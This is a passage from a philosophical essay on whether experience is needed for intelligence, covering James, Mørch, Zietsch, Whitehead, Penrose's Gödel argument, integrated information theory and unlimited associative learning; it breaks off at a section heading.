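### Why harmful things hurt

James also argued that feelings affect behaviour, contrary to epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no physical effects. The biologist T. H. Huxley had illustrated this view by comparing consciousness to a steam engine's whistle, which the engine produces but which does nothing to move the train.

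James replied that if Huxley were right, it would be very odd that burns, hunger and suffocation feel bad while food and rest feel good. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection can explain this match between what feels good and what helps an animal survive. An animal that enjoyed suffocating might put its head under water and "enjoy a longevity of four or five minutes". But if feelings do nothing, it would make no difference to survival if burns were delightful and breathing were agony, so selection couldn't have produced the match.

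The standard reply is that useless features can evolve as by-products of useful ones. Zietsch (2024), in *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness*, gives the example of men's nipples. Pain might similarly be a useless by-product of the brain activity that keeps us away from fires.

Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, shows that James knew about by-products and had ways of recognising them. James thought a morbid fear of heights was probably one, because it varies enormously between people and does more harm than good. By contrast, nearly everyone has the pains and pleasures connected with staying alive, and these form a complex and stable pattern. For example, almost anyone, in any culture, would rather have chapped lips than pass a gallstone. Biologists usually take such order as a sign that selection has shaped a trait. Klein limits the argument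 to these vital feelings, since tastes in music or alcohol vary too much.

However, a by-product can get its order from whatever produces it, just as the shadow of a complicated machine is also complicated. If more serious injuries cause more brain activity, more intense feelings might be a by-product of that activity. But this doesn't explain why injury feels unpleasant rather than pleasant.

Zietsch lists 13 situations that would have affected our ancestors' survival or reproduction, such as looking over a cliff edge or eating a rich meal. If each could equally well have felt pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, the chance of all 13 matching would be 1 in 3¹³, or about 1 in 1.6 million. He calls this a crude illustration, and it probably overstates the coincidence. If one brain system registers most threats, a single link between it and unpleasantness would account for many of the matches.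 Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, says only that a different arrangement would be more likely than not, perhaps far more likely, which is enough to make the match worth explaining.

### Feelings that cause by how they feel

The most serious problem for James is that rivals to the view he opposes may do no better. The philosophers William Robinson and Joseph Corabi have pointed out that saying pain has effects isn't enough, because pain might have had different effects. Mørch accepts this criticism and thinks only her own view avoids it.

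| View | What it says about pain in general | What it must add to explain why harmful things hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Epiphenomenalism | Some brain state produces it, and it does nothing | That this brain state causes avoidance |
| Physicalism | It is some brain state | That this brain state causes avoidance |
| Interactionist dualism | It is not physical but has physical effects | That its effect is avoidance |
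| Phenomenal powers | It has its effects because of how it feels | Nothing, for someone who knows how pain feels |

The phenomenal powers view is that pain makes a creature try to avoid it simply because it feels bad, and pleasure makes a creature pursue it simply because it feels good. Other motives can interfere, as when someone puts up with the sting of cleaning a wound.

Mørch supports this with a thought experiment about Maya, who has never been able to feel pain and has never learned that people avoid it. After doctors cure her, she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya would know immediately, from this one experience, that the feeling will make anyone who has it try to avoid it. Someone seeing a magnet for the first time couldn't tell by looking at it what it would do to another magnet. Mørch also finds it inconceivable that pain could make someone want more of it purely because of how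 it feels.

If Mørch is right, natural selection will favour creatures that find harmful things painful, because they will try to avoid those things and so tend to live longer than creatures that find them pleasant. Mørch thinks this supports panpsychism too. If feelings are the only causes whose workings we understand from the inside, and other causes have the same basic nature, then the powers of matter are feelings or something like them. The second premise makes the same leap from one known case to all matter as the argument from physics.

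### Zietsch's objections

Zietsch doubts that the story about Maya shows what Mørch needs it to show. A nail through the foot is horrible to imagine whether or not it hurts, and we have associated pain with injury since before we can remember. Our confidence about what Maya would know may come from those associations. He adds that he likes the pain itself when he bites the inside of his cheek, up to the point where he might damage it.

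Mørch has answers to such cases. She says masochists pursue pain for some pleasure that comes with it. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia report pain but don't mind it. Following the philosopher Nikola Grahek, Mørch concludes that ordinary pain has two felt parts, a sensation and an unpleasantness, and that people with asymbolia have only the sensation. She could say the same about Zietsch's cheek. He expects such a reply, and objects that if "pain" just means whatever people avoid, the view becomes true by definition. Mørch can avoid this by identifying unpleasantness by how it feels, but then it is hard to see how anyone could check whether Zietsch's cheek has it.

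Zietsch also imagines a mad scientist who rewires a brain so that pain leads to something other than avoidance. This seems possible in principle, because pain signals travel along nerve pathways that could be connected differently. According to Zietsch, Mørch holds that no such rewiring is possible. She could, however, allow rewiring that changes only how the person moves, since on her view pain produces only an attempt to get away. Someone whose muscles did the opposite of what they tried to do would still be making that attempt. Zietsch and Mørch disagree about whether the scientist could rewire the attempt itself.

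Goff, although a panpsychist, has suggested another explanation for why Mørch's claim seems so compelling. Pursuing pain for its own sake might be deeply irrational, and we might mistake this for impossibility. Mørch replies that people who think so should try to imagine pursuing pain this way, and predicts that they will fail.

Zietsch himself proposes that feelings become good or bad through learning. Natural selection has built in a tendency to avoid burns and other threats. A baby, perhaps before birth, has certain sensations whenever it detects such a threat, and learns to interpret those sensations as bad. Colours feel neutral because they don't reliably accompany danger or reward. As evidence that interpretation matters, he suggests pressing a fingernail into your palm until it hurts a little, then imagining exactly the same sensation in your eyeball.

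This would reverse the order that the panpsychist needs, because the organism would already avoid threats and learn from them before anything felt unpleasant. Purposeful behaviour would then explain the unpleasantness. But Zietsch says that interpreting something as bad changes the experience without itself being a conscious process, and he doesn't explain why it changes the experience for the worse, which is close to the question he started with. A real Maya would provide useful evidence, especially if her first pain came without a visible injury, since she might find it merely strange if Zietsch is right.

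### From trying to succeeding

Another of Zietsch's objections is a stronger challenge to the argument from experience to intelligence. Zietsch asks what exactly pain is supposed to necessitate. Someone whose hand is under a hot tap can pull it away or turn off the water, and someone with a headache can take a painkiller, drink some water or think about something else. Pain can't make a person do all of these, and it can't always make them do the same one, because turning off a tap doesn't help with a stubbed toe.

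Mørch answers that pain necessitates trying, and that what people try may depend on what they believe is possible. This seems an adequate defence of her view, but it leaves the choice of means to beliefs, and choosing means is the part that takes intelligence. If intelligence is reaching a fixed goal by varied means, as James put it, pain at most supplies the goal. Mørch also concedes that her view may not predict that attempts succeed. She suggests that natural selection might favour creatures whose attempts work, or that success could be a background assumption.

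Feelings could also help an animal find the means to its goals, as in Solms and colleagues' example of the burning building. But to steer by how it feels, an animal has to remember how it felt a moment ago and compare that with how it feels now. A bacterium makes the same kind of comparison using chemical marks on its receptors. Memory and comparison guide the movement, and having an experience doesn't by itself provide either.

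An electron, for example, could have an experience without being intelligent in any sense that would distinguish it from a marble. Even if it feels a faint pull towards a proton, it still responds as its physical situation determines, learns nothing from earlier encounters and can't look for a way round an obstacle.

One way to fill the gap would be to extend Mørch's view to thoughts. Some philosophers hold that thinking has a feel of its own, apart from any images or words that come with it. Goff has argued that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if such thoughts just happened to lead to beliefs and actions that make sense given those thoughts. Mørch suggests that thoughts might lead to sensible actions because of how they feel, as pain leads to avoidance, though she says that this is much harder to judge. This might explain how a person works out that the tap is the problem, but it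 wouldn't explain what an amoeba or an electron does unless they have thoughts too.

If both stages of the argument succeeded, intelligence would consist of experience organised in the right way, and feelings would help produce intelligent behaviour. This would establish that nothing is intelligent without experience (claim A), and would partly support the claim that experience explains intelligence (claim B). But all matter would have experience, so its presence wouldn't show which things are intelligent. The argument therefore doesn't show that every living thing is intelligent (claim C), or that only living things are, since the matter in a robot would have experience too.

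### Whitehead on reason

Alfred North Whitehead tried to connect experience with intelligence by finding the beginnings of purpose throughout nature. He thought the world consists of brief events rather than lasting bits of matter. Each event takes in something of what came before it, which is a simple kind of experience, and is at least slightly open to what might come next. Consciousness comes much later, when an organism can contrast how things are with how they might be.

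In his 1929 Princeton lectures, *The Function of Reason*, Whitehead asks why complex life evolved at all, given that living things are bad at lasting. He says a rock can survive for 800 million years, but a tree lives about a thousand, a dog about twelve and an insect about one. He writes that "the art of persistence is to be dead." He concludes that living things have three urges: to live, to live well and to live better. Reason, in his account, serves all three by directing and criticising the pursuit of an end that exists "in imagination but not in fact".

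Whitehead's comparison with rocks is less of a puzzle than he thought. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and rocks leave none. An insect that lives for a year may belong to a line that has lasted for hundreds of millions of years. This explains how short-lived organisms can flourish, but it doesn't show that Whitehead was wrong to see purpose in animal behaviour.

Whitehead had a more direct argument for purpose. He described the battleship *Utah* carrying the American president-elect around South America, and thought it ridiculous to say that its builders had no more aim in assembling the iron than waves have in beating on the coast of Maine. He also remarked that scientists whose purpose is to prove that they are purposeless "constitute an interesting subject for study". These examples show that people have purposes. But a functionalist can agree, and explain the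 builders' purpose as a plan in their brains that guides what they do. The battleship example doesn't show whether such a plan must also involve experience.

Whitehead comes closest to ordinary ideas of intelligence when he writes about novelty. He says a way of life starts as a new means of survival, works well for a time, and eventually has nothing new to offer. The species can then try something different or settle into repetition. For Whitehead, reason picks out a promising novelty and turns it into a purpose. In a life that has become repetitive, "there is no room for Reason". By this standard, something can be alive and full of experience without exercising any reason, so Whitehead's account is poor support for claim C. Like Mørch's view, it also leaves out how an organism recognises which novelty is promising.

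Matthew Segall, a present-day follower of Whitehead, applies the word "reason" more widely. In *Part V: Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence*, he finds reason dimly at work wherever anything reaches towards a possibility, including an electron that settles into its orbital, though he stresses that the degrees differ radically. But the electron doesn't choose between different means, so if its behaviour counts as reason, the word no longer distinguishes intelligence.

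### Organisms, rocks and the combination problem

Whitehead's followers say that a stone has no mind of its own because nothing gathers its many tiny experiences into one. Segall calls it "a crowd of feelings with no presiding member". An animal's body is different because it passes influences from one part to another and brings them together. When you pick up a stone, your muscles and nerves carry its weight to your brain, where you feel it as a single heaviness. Whitehead compared the body to an amplifier. The stone has no comparable arrangement, so there is nothing it is like to be the whole stone. (Segall notes a resemblance to integrated information theory.)

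This distinction depends on organisation, which led the anthropologist Terrence Deacon to ask what the tiny experiences add. If the arrangement of the parts explains why dogs have minds and rocks don't, we could drop the assumption that the parts have experience. Segall replies that this would leave a gap between matter without any feeling and a creature that feels. He may be right, but his reply concerns how experience arises at all. Deacon's point about intelligence stands, because the arrangement separates the dog from the rock.

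Panpsychists also have to explain how many small experiences could make up one larger subject, which philosophers call the combination problem. James argued in 1890 that a hundred feelings put together are still a hundred feelings, each closed off from the others. A single consciousness of them all would be an entirely new, hundred-and-first feeling.

Some panpsychists say that small experiences add up to large ones. Goff has argued that this is implausible, and Zietsch finds it hard to imagine how it would work. Others say that a new experience emerges when the small ones have the right arrangement. This view needs extra laws of nature to determine when that happens, much as dualism does. Segall puts Whitehead in the second group. Whitehead wrote that "the many become one, and are increased by one", meaning that each new moment of experience draws on earlier ones without being just their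 sum. On this view, James described the problem correctly, but the view doesn't explain which arrangements produce a new subject or why.

The problem is especially awkward for anyone who wants experience to explain behaviour. Suppose a hungry dog is walking to its bowl. If its hunger is just the sum of what its particles feel, then a vast number of tiny urges, none of them for food, must somehow add up to wanting food. If the hunger is something new and changes how the particles move, then the laws that govern the particles elsewhere can't fully explain how they move in a dog. If it is something new but doesn't change how they move, it has no effect on what the dog does, just as Huxley's steam whistle has no effect on the locomotive.

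Segall says that Whitehead accepted this last consequence and denied that physical causes are enough to explain everything physical. This gives up the main advantage of Russellian monism, which was that feelings could matter without any change to physics. Whitehead admitted that no one had observed an animal's body breaking a physical or chemical law, but he answered that laws such as the conservation of energy don't settle exactly what a body will do. This is true of that law on its own, which doesn't determine where billiard balls will stop. But the laws of motion constrain what a body does much more tightly, and no one has found that they fail in animals' bodies.

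### What Whiteheadians say about machines

If there is experience in every physical event, there is some in a computer. The philosopher David Chalmers has remarked that this makes it very easy to conclude that large language models are conscious. Segall rejects that conclusion because he thinks a server farm is a heap, like the stone. In his view, the events in its circuits have faint experiences, but no central experience brings them together, so the language model itself isn't a subject.

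This reply fits what Whiteheadians say about rocks, but a computer is much more organised than a rock. Its parts pass signals to each other and combine them, as the amplifier in Whitehead's comparison does. Segall would need to say what kind of combining produces a subject and show that computers lack it. He adds that language models can't become conscious because they have no metabolism, no vulnerability and nothing to lose. These reasons are about life, similar to Jonas's, and don't follow from the claim that experience is everywhere.

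Whether language models are intelligent is a different matter. Segall calls automated computation a triumph of the cunning that Whitehead associated with Ulysses, who shares practical reason with the foxes. He thinks a machine could help Ulysses chart a course but couldn't make him care about getting home to Ithaca. Under a functional definition of intelligence, charting the course well counts as some intelligence. So if Segall is right about both points, a machine can have at least some intelligence without having any experience.

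He also says that a language model recombines what people have written and "does not originate". In *Human Consciousness and Machine Intelligence*, an edited conversation with the podcaster Kent Bye, he argues that such models don't understand anything they say. As an example of a machine's stupidity, he describes his robot vacuum cleaner, which twice ran over dog mess that a cat would have avoided without thinking. This shows that one machine lacked a sense of what matters in its surroundings, but it is weak evidence about machines in general. Language models do solve problems whose solutions were not in their training data. Denying that this is real originality because the models don't experience it would assume claim A instead of supporting it.

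Segall is more open to sentience in other kinds of machine. In the same conversation, he says that systems combining living cells with computers might be sentient in a new way, and not just good imitations.

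## Whether there can be intelligence without experience

When Segall denies that language models understand what they write, he relies on something like claim A, that nothing is intelligent without experience. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has defended this claim more directly than most. He argues that intelligence requires understanding, which in turn requires experience.

### Penrose's chain

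Penrose set out the argument at a 2018 conference in Milan, whose talks appear in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Natural Intelligence* (Penrose, Severino and colleagues, 2022):

1. Intelligence requires understanding.
2. Understanding requires awareness.
3. So intelligence requires awareness.

He uses "awareness" to mean much the same as experience. MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, quotes him as saying that "no computer has any awareness of what it does". If so, no computer is intelligent.

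Penrose starts from ordinary usage, in which it would be odd to call someone intelligent who understood nothing. He also uses chess positions to show the difference between understanding and calculation. In some, a wall of pawns keeps the opponent out. A person sees that the wall will hold, but a program that only calculates moves might break it to win a piece.

This is a good test of whether a player has grasped the position, but not of whether the player is aware. If a newer program left the wall alone, Penrose would hardly conclude that it had become conscious. "Understanding" can mean an ability, such as knowing what follows from an idea and using it in new cases, or it can mean the feeling of something making sense. The first step of the argument is plausible if the word means the ability, and the second is plausible if it means the feeling, but the conclusion follows only if the word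 means the same thing in both steps.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose's best-known argument that computers don't understand mathematics relies on a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, and a computer can apply such rules.

For any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, there is a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), it would have proved a falsehood. So if F proves only truths, it can't prove G(F), and G(F) is true. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that G(F) is true, so their understanding can't be F. Since the same argument applies to any other such system, he concludes that no computation has mathematical understanding.

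Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replies that we can see only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove that too. To conclude that G(F) is true, we would have to know that F never contradicts itself. This may be easy for a short list of axioms, but the system that describes a mathematician's reasoning could be as complicated as a whole brain. There is no reason to think anyone could look at such a system and tell that it was consistent.

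One of Penrose's examples is Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of numbers always eventually reach zero, though they usually grow enormously first. The standard axioms of arithmetic are too weak to prove this, but the axioms of set theory are strong enough, and a computer can follow those too. The example shows that understanding goes beyond one particular set of rules, but Penrose needs to show that it goes beyond any set of rules a computer could follow.

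Chalmers thinks that Penrose has a better argument, which most commentators missed. Simplified, it runs:

1. Suppose I know that F captures my reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so I know that F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F".
3. So I know that G(F′) is true.
4. F′ can't prove G(F′).
5. But I am now equivalent to F′, because I am F plus the knowledge that I am F.
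6. This is a contradiction, so I can't know that F captures my reasoning.

The argument doesn't require anyone to inspect F and see that it is consistent. Chalmers traces the contradiction to step 2, where I claim to know for certain that my reasoning is sound. He shows that this claim causes trouble for any reasoner, whether or not it is a computer. Let B(G) mean that the reasoner believes G. Using a method like Gödel's, we can construct a sentence for which

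$$G \leftrightarrow \neg B(G)$$

G amounts to "I do not believe G". A reasoner that believed G would end up believing both that it believes G and that it doesn't. The reasoner can work this out, so if it is certain that it never contradicts itself, it concludes that it doesn't believe G. This conclusion is equivalent to G, so the reasoner now believes G and has contradicted itself.

Chalmers concludes that our reasoning may be sound but that we can't be completely certain it is. Penrose blames the contradiction on the assumption that we are computers, but the contradiction arises without that assumption. This reply seems convincing, and we give up very little by accepting it, since few mathematicians would claim to be infallible.

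Even if Penrose's argument that understanding isn't computation worked, it wouldn't show that understanding requires awareness. He connects the two by suggesting that both depend on quantum events in microtubules inside neurons, which he thinks no computer could reproduce. Chalmers asks why these events should give rise to experience any more than computations should.

### A theorem proved by machines

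In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

This doesn't refute the argument from Gödel's theorem, because Penrose never denied that computers can prove theorems. In principle, a program could prove any provable theorem by checking every possible proof in order, but in practice this is hopeless for hard problems. If a proof had 1,000 steps and each step could go only ten ways, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences to try. To find a long proof, a mathematician or a machine has to pick out the promising ideas, and this is a large part of what people mean by mathematical intelligence.

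Penrose could keep his chain of reasoning by denying that the models are intelligent. But if a mathematician had proved the conjecture, her colleagues would have called her highly intelligent because of the proof, without asking about her inner life. If the same proof is no evidence of intelligence in a machine, "intelligence" must include awareness by definition. Claim A would then be true, but we would learn nothing from it about what a system without awareness can do, and we would need another word for the ability to solve hard problems.

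He could add that the intelligence belongs to the people who built the models and wrote the mathematics they learned from, much as Chollet says of a chess program and its programmers. This is partly true, as it is of a student with good teachers. But nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the models couldn't have copied the proof.

The other way to keep the chain is to accept that the models are aware. Penrose would then have to withdraw his claim that no computer is aware. He would also lose his reason for bringing in quantum physics, because the models run on ordinary chips. Anyone who accepts Anil Seth's biological naturalism must reject this option, because that view makes a living substrate necessary for consciousness, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* explains.

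People without these commitments could more easily accept that the models are aware, but they would need evidence other than the proof. If they infer awareness from the proof on the grounds that intelligence requires awareness, they are assuming claim A. Reber and his colleagues have the same problem when they infer from the behavior of bacteria that bacteria feel.

It seems more reasonable to reject the second step of the chain and say that the models understand in the sense of having an ability. This leaves open whether they have any experience, so the proof doesn't show that claim A is false. To show that, someone would need a good reason to think the models feel nothing.

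### Two tollbooths

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory could supply such a reason. Christof Koch, one of its main advocates, writes in The MIT Press Reader that it is a "myth" that consciousness is intimately related to intelligence.

The theory starts from features that every experience is supposed to have, such as unity. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, give the example of seeing the word HONEYMOON, which differs from having separate experiences of HONEY and MOON. They infer that whatever physically supports an experience must be unified too, meaning that its parts affect each other so thoroughly that dividing it would lose something.

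The theory's measure of this is φ, or "small phi". To calculate it, a researcher considers every way of cutting the system's internal connections and finds the cut that least changes how the system's present state constrains its past and future states. If that cut changes nothing, φ is zero, and the system as a whole has no experience. Where integrated systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ has experience.

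A simple example shows how two systems can behave identically and still differ in φ. Suppose a tollbooth opens its gate after eight coins. It keeps count with three switches, A, B and C, each of which is on (1) or off (0). Here are two ways to build it:

- **Chain counter.** A flips at every coin. B flips if A was on. C flips if A and B were both on.
- **Loop counter.** B takes A's previous setting, and C takes B's. A takes the opposite of C's previous setting, unless A was on and B was off, in which case it copies C.

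| Coins so far | Chain counter (A, B, C) | Loop counter (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 110 | 101 |
| 4 | 001 | 110 |
| 5 | 101 | 111 |
| 6 | 011 | 011 |
| 7 | 111 | 001 |
| 8 | Gate opens, back to 000 | Gate opens, back to 000 |

A driver could never tell which counter was inside. But in the chain counter, A affects B and C, and neither affects A. Cutting the connections from B and C to A changes nothing, because there are none, so φ is zero. In the loop counter, A affects B, B affects C and C affects A. However we divide the switches, we cut at least one of these connections in each direction, and each connection always makes a difference to what happens next, so φ is above zero.

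*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) analyses three counters of this kind. It also calculates Φ, or "big phi", which is the theory's measure of how much experience a system has:

$$\Phi = \sum \varphi_d + \sum \varphi_r$$

The first sum covers every group of parts whose cause and effect within the system can't be broken down into those of smaller groups. The second covers the overlaps among these causes and effects. One of the three counters has a Φ of 21.01 and another has 3.64, although they do the same job. The third, like the chain counter, has a φ of zero as a whole and splits into smaller pieces.

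The paper argues that a system without feedback loops could do anything a system with them can do, though it might need many more parts. According to the theory, a system without feedback loops has no experience as a whole.

### A computer that simulates four units

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies integrated information theory to a simple computer that simulates another system. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes the results in more detail.

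The system to be simulated has four units, each of which can be on or off. It forms a single integrated whole, with a high Φ for its size. The computer has 117 units, including a clock, a stored program and registers that hold the current state of the simulation. It takes eight steps to compute one step of the four-unit system, but it reproduces that system's sequence of states for as long as it runs.

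The computer as a whole has a φ of zero. It breaks up into 24 small pieces, none with a Φ above 6, because its signals have to pass through a few bottlenecks. Treating groups of its units as larger components doesn't change the conclusion. The computer's causal structure also stayed much the same when the researchers had it simulate a different four-unit system, even though that system's causal structure was very different from the first one's.

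Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating every neuron, without having the person's experiences. If so, claim A is false under any functional definition of intelligence. Their conclusion wouldn't apply to every possible machine, since chips with connections more like a brain's might be integrated.

Each of the 24 pieces has a trace of experience, but this doesn't save claim A, because the computer as a whole does the simulating, and it has no experience. The traces also stay nearly the same whatever the computer is doing, so they couldn't explain how it does it. Claim B, that experience explains intelligence, would therefore be false, at least for such a computer.

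### Why many people reject the theory

The theory's separation of consciousness from intelligence is only as credible as the theory itself. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, objects that the theory implies some very simple things are conscious, such as a two-dimensional grid of simple components, though not a single row of them. Tononi accepts this. Aaronson admires his honesty but thinks such a prediction should make us reexamine why we believed the theory.

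In the theory's own calculations, wiring alone can make a large difference to Φ. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* reports a Φ of 7.65 for six units in a ring and 6,747 for six units with a more elaborate pattern of connections. It is hard to believe that the second network has hundreds of times more experience than the first, when neither does anything we would normally associate with a mind. A defender can reply that our intuitions about small networks are worthless. That may be right, but the theory's inference from the unity of experience to the unity of its physical basis also relies on intuition.

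Chalmers defends an opposing principle in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, that two systems have the same experiences if their functional organisation is the same in enough detail. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) uses a case like the ones Chalmers described, in which surgeons give Mary a device that does exactly the same job as part of her brain but is less integrated, and a switch to change between the two. According to integrated information theory, her experience could change with each flip of the switch, but she would go on saying that nothing had happened. The paper argues that the theory can't explain how she could notice the change.

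A defender could reply that Mary wouldn't notice, because noticing is something a brain does and her brain would be doing the same things as before. This is strange but not contradictory, though it makes the theory hard to test. Scientists find out whether people are conscious of something mainly by asking them, and two systems that behave identically will always give the same answers, so no experiment that relies on reports could show that only one of them has experience.

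Defenders point to the theory's success with human brains. Tononi and Koch note that the cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it don't report any loss of consciousness. The theory explains this by the cerebellum's modular wiring, which integrates little information. This is good evidence that integration matters in human brains, but weaker evidence that a computer feels nothing, because rival theories can also explain the finding by the kind of processing the cerebellum does.

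### What people can do without awareness

Whatever the right theory of consciousness is, psychologists can test whether people need awareness to do intelligent things. The best-known evidence that they don't comes from blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when researchers ask them to guess, they do far better than chance at pointing to lights or telling lines apart there.

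Other experiments test people with normal vision by showing them words or pictures too briefly to see clearly. In 2014, Tononi and Koch listed several things people could apparently do without awareness, including simple arithmetic, detecting the meaning of words and recognising that something in a scene was out of place.

In *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, the neurologist Boly (2026) argues that most such findings come from poor measurement. This is a notable change because she also works on integrated information theory. She identifies two main problems.

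Many of the experiments allowed only two answers, "seen" or "not seen". Someone who noticed a flicker but couldn't say what it was might well answer "not seen". The Perceptual Awareness Scale has four levels: no experience, a glimpse of something unidentifiable, an almost clear experience and a clear one. Participants help to construct the scale by describing their experiences of faint stimuli. Boly reports that in studies using the scale properly, people do no better than chance when they report no experience. She cites a 2008 study in which Morten Overgaard and colleagues describe the vision of a person with blindsight as degraded but conscious.

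Researchers have also often picked out "unaware" participants or trials after the experiment. Suppose 100 people each see just enough to choose correctly between two answers 55 per cent of the time. If researchers test each person's awareness with 40 such questions, about 30 people will, by chance, get 20 or fewer right and seem to be guessing. Those 30 will be right about 55 per cent of the time, on average, on a second task that depends on the same faint vision, so it will look as though people who saw nothing did better than chance. This is called regression to the mean, and Boly says that awareness reliably predicts performance once researchers correct for it.

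She adds evidence from patients with severe brain injuries. Doctors send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record the electrical response across the scalp. In conscious people the response is long-lasting, widespread and varied, while in dreamless sleep it is brief and local. The Perturbational Complexity Index turns this difference into one number. Among patients who can't communicate but follow a moving object with their eyes or respond to commands, about 95 per cent have a high score.

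These results make blindsight much weaker evidence for intelligence without experience than it once seemed, but they don't show that awareness improves performance. A brighter or longer flash gives the brain more information, which could both improve performance and produce a glimpse, even if the glimpse doesn't help. When people report no experience, the flash may have been too weak to help them. The 95 per cent figure is also only a correlation, between purposeful behaviour and a high score. The score is an indirect sign of consciousness that researchers calibrated on people who could report their experiences.

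The extent of unconscious processing is still hotly debated, according to *Studying unconscious processing contention and consensus* (Dienes, Elosegi and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by a large group of specialists. It would help if laboratories that disagree ran the same experiments with a graded scale and agreed in advance which trials would count as unaware.

Boly also accepts that conscious people do much of their thinking unconsciously. When you speak, you may have only a vague idea of what you want to say, and brain regions such as Broca's area turn it into fluent sentences without your knowing how. So even if people need awareness to start a purposeful action, some of the most intelligent steps may be unconscious.

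She also describes opposite cases, such as experienced meditators who report vivid awareness without thought or any sense of self. These cases suggest that experience can occur without intelligent activity, which is compatible with claim A.

### Necessary, useful or irrelevant

Even if people can do nothing intelligent without awareness, it doesn't follow that all intelligence requires experience. Every animal that flies under its own power flaps its wings, but aeroplanes fly without flapping. We can learn from experiments on people how human brains work, but not what is possible for a system built differently. To show that all intelligence requires experience, we would need an argument like Penrose's, and his depends on an unclear notion of understanding.

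The human evidence fits better with the view that experience is how animals happen to achieve intelligence. Boly offers an explanation based on integrated information theory. In computer simulations, simple artificial creatures evolved highly integrated networks when their environment was complex and their energy and wiring were limited. An integrated network can perform many functions with few parts. If integration brings experience, evolution would have produced conscious animals by selecting for efficient ones, whereas engineers with plenty of chips and power can do without integration.

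On this explanation, animals need integration to be intelligent efficiently, and experience comes with it. If Mørch is right that feelings motivate animals by how they feel, experience contributes more directly to intelligence. Either way, a machine could reach the same goals by other means.

The claim that experience is irrelevant to intelligence can mean two things. The first is that we can judge whether something is intelligent without knowing whether it feels anything. This follows from Legg and Hutter's definition, and mathematicians already judge proofs this way. The second is that experience never helps any system to be intelligent. This claim is much stronger, and neither the tollbooths nor the machine proof supports it, because some systems could be intelligent without experience while others rely on it.

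## Accounts that limit minds to animals with certain kinds of learning or brains

Most biological theories of consciousness place its origin after the first living things and the first nervous systems, as Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg (2025) point out in *Consciousness: its goals, its functions and the emergence of a new category of selection*. Two of these theories are unusually specific about which animals have experience. Jablonka and Ginsburg look for a demanding kind of learning, while Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt look for certain brain structures. Both pairs arrive at nearly the same list: vertebrates, at least some arthropods (the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs), and cephalopods such as the octopus.

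### Open-ended learning

A sea slug can learn that one event predicts another. Ginsburg and Jablonka think an animal could do this without experience. They connect experience with a more powerful ability, unlimited associative learning, which lets an animal form far more associations than it could ever get round to in its lifetime. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, describe five features of it. Suppose a young bird is learning about wasps:

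| Feature | What the bird can learn |
|---|---|
| Compound stimuli | Stripes and buzzing together mean a sting, even if neither does alone |
| Novel stimuli | It can learn this about an insect to which it has no inborn reaction |
| Second-order conditioning | Once wasps mean stings, a papery nest can come to mean wasps |
| Trace conditioning | It can connect the buzzing with the sting even if the buzzing stops a few seconds earlier |
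| Flexible values | If the wasps it meets no longer sting, it soon stops avoiding them |

Birch and colleagues treat this kind of learning as a "transition marker", a sign that a major change in evolution is complete. They take the idea from research on the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but most accept that certain capacities, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction, are together enough for it. The chemist Tibor Gánti looked for a single sign that all of them were present, and proposed the ability to pass on an unlimited range of inherited variations. The argument about experience has the same form:

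1. In a living organism, eight capacities are together enough for experience. They are making information widely available in the brain, binding features into objects, attention, representing the world and the body, integrating information over time, valuing things, acting through a body, and distinguishing oneself from everything else.
2. Unlimited associative learning could not have evolved in an organism that lacked any of the eight.
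3. So an organism that has evolved this kind of learning has experience.

The wasp example makes step 2 plausible. The bird has to combine what it sees with what it hears, pick the wasp out from the background and keep the buzzing in mind until the sting. To learn from its own actions, it also has to distinguish movements it caused from those it didn't.

Irvine (2021) objects in *Assessing unlimited associative learning as a transition marker* that some of the features just restate the capacities. Trace conditioning, for example, tests whether an animal integrates information over time. She thinks other capacities, such as acting through a body, would be easier to detect by testing whether the animal represents itself moving through space. This is a fair criticism of the claim to have found a single sign of all the capacities, but the tests could still be useful.

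Step 1 is more doubtful. Some philosophers think that a creature is conscious only if it represents its own mental states, an ability that isn't among the eight capacities. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks that an animal could have all the intelligence this learning requires and feel nothing, and he limits felt experience to some birds and mammals. Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, argues that trace conditioning clearly counts as evidence of consciousness on only a handful of theories. If so, this method depends on theories of consciousness, which it was meant to do without.

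### Which animals learn this way

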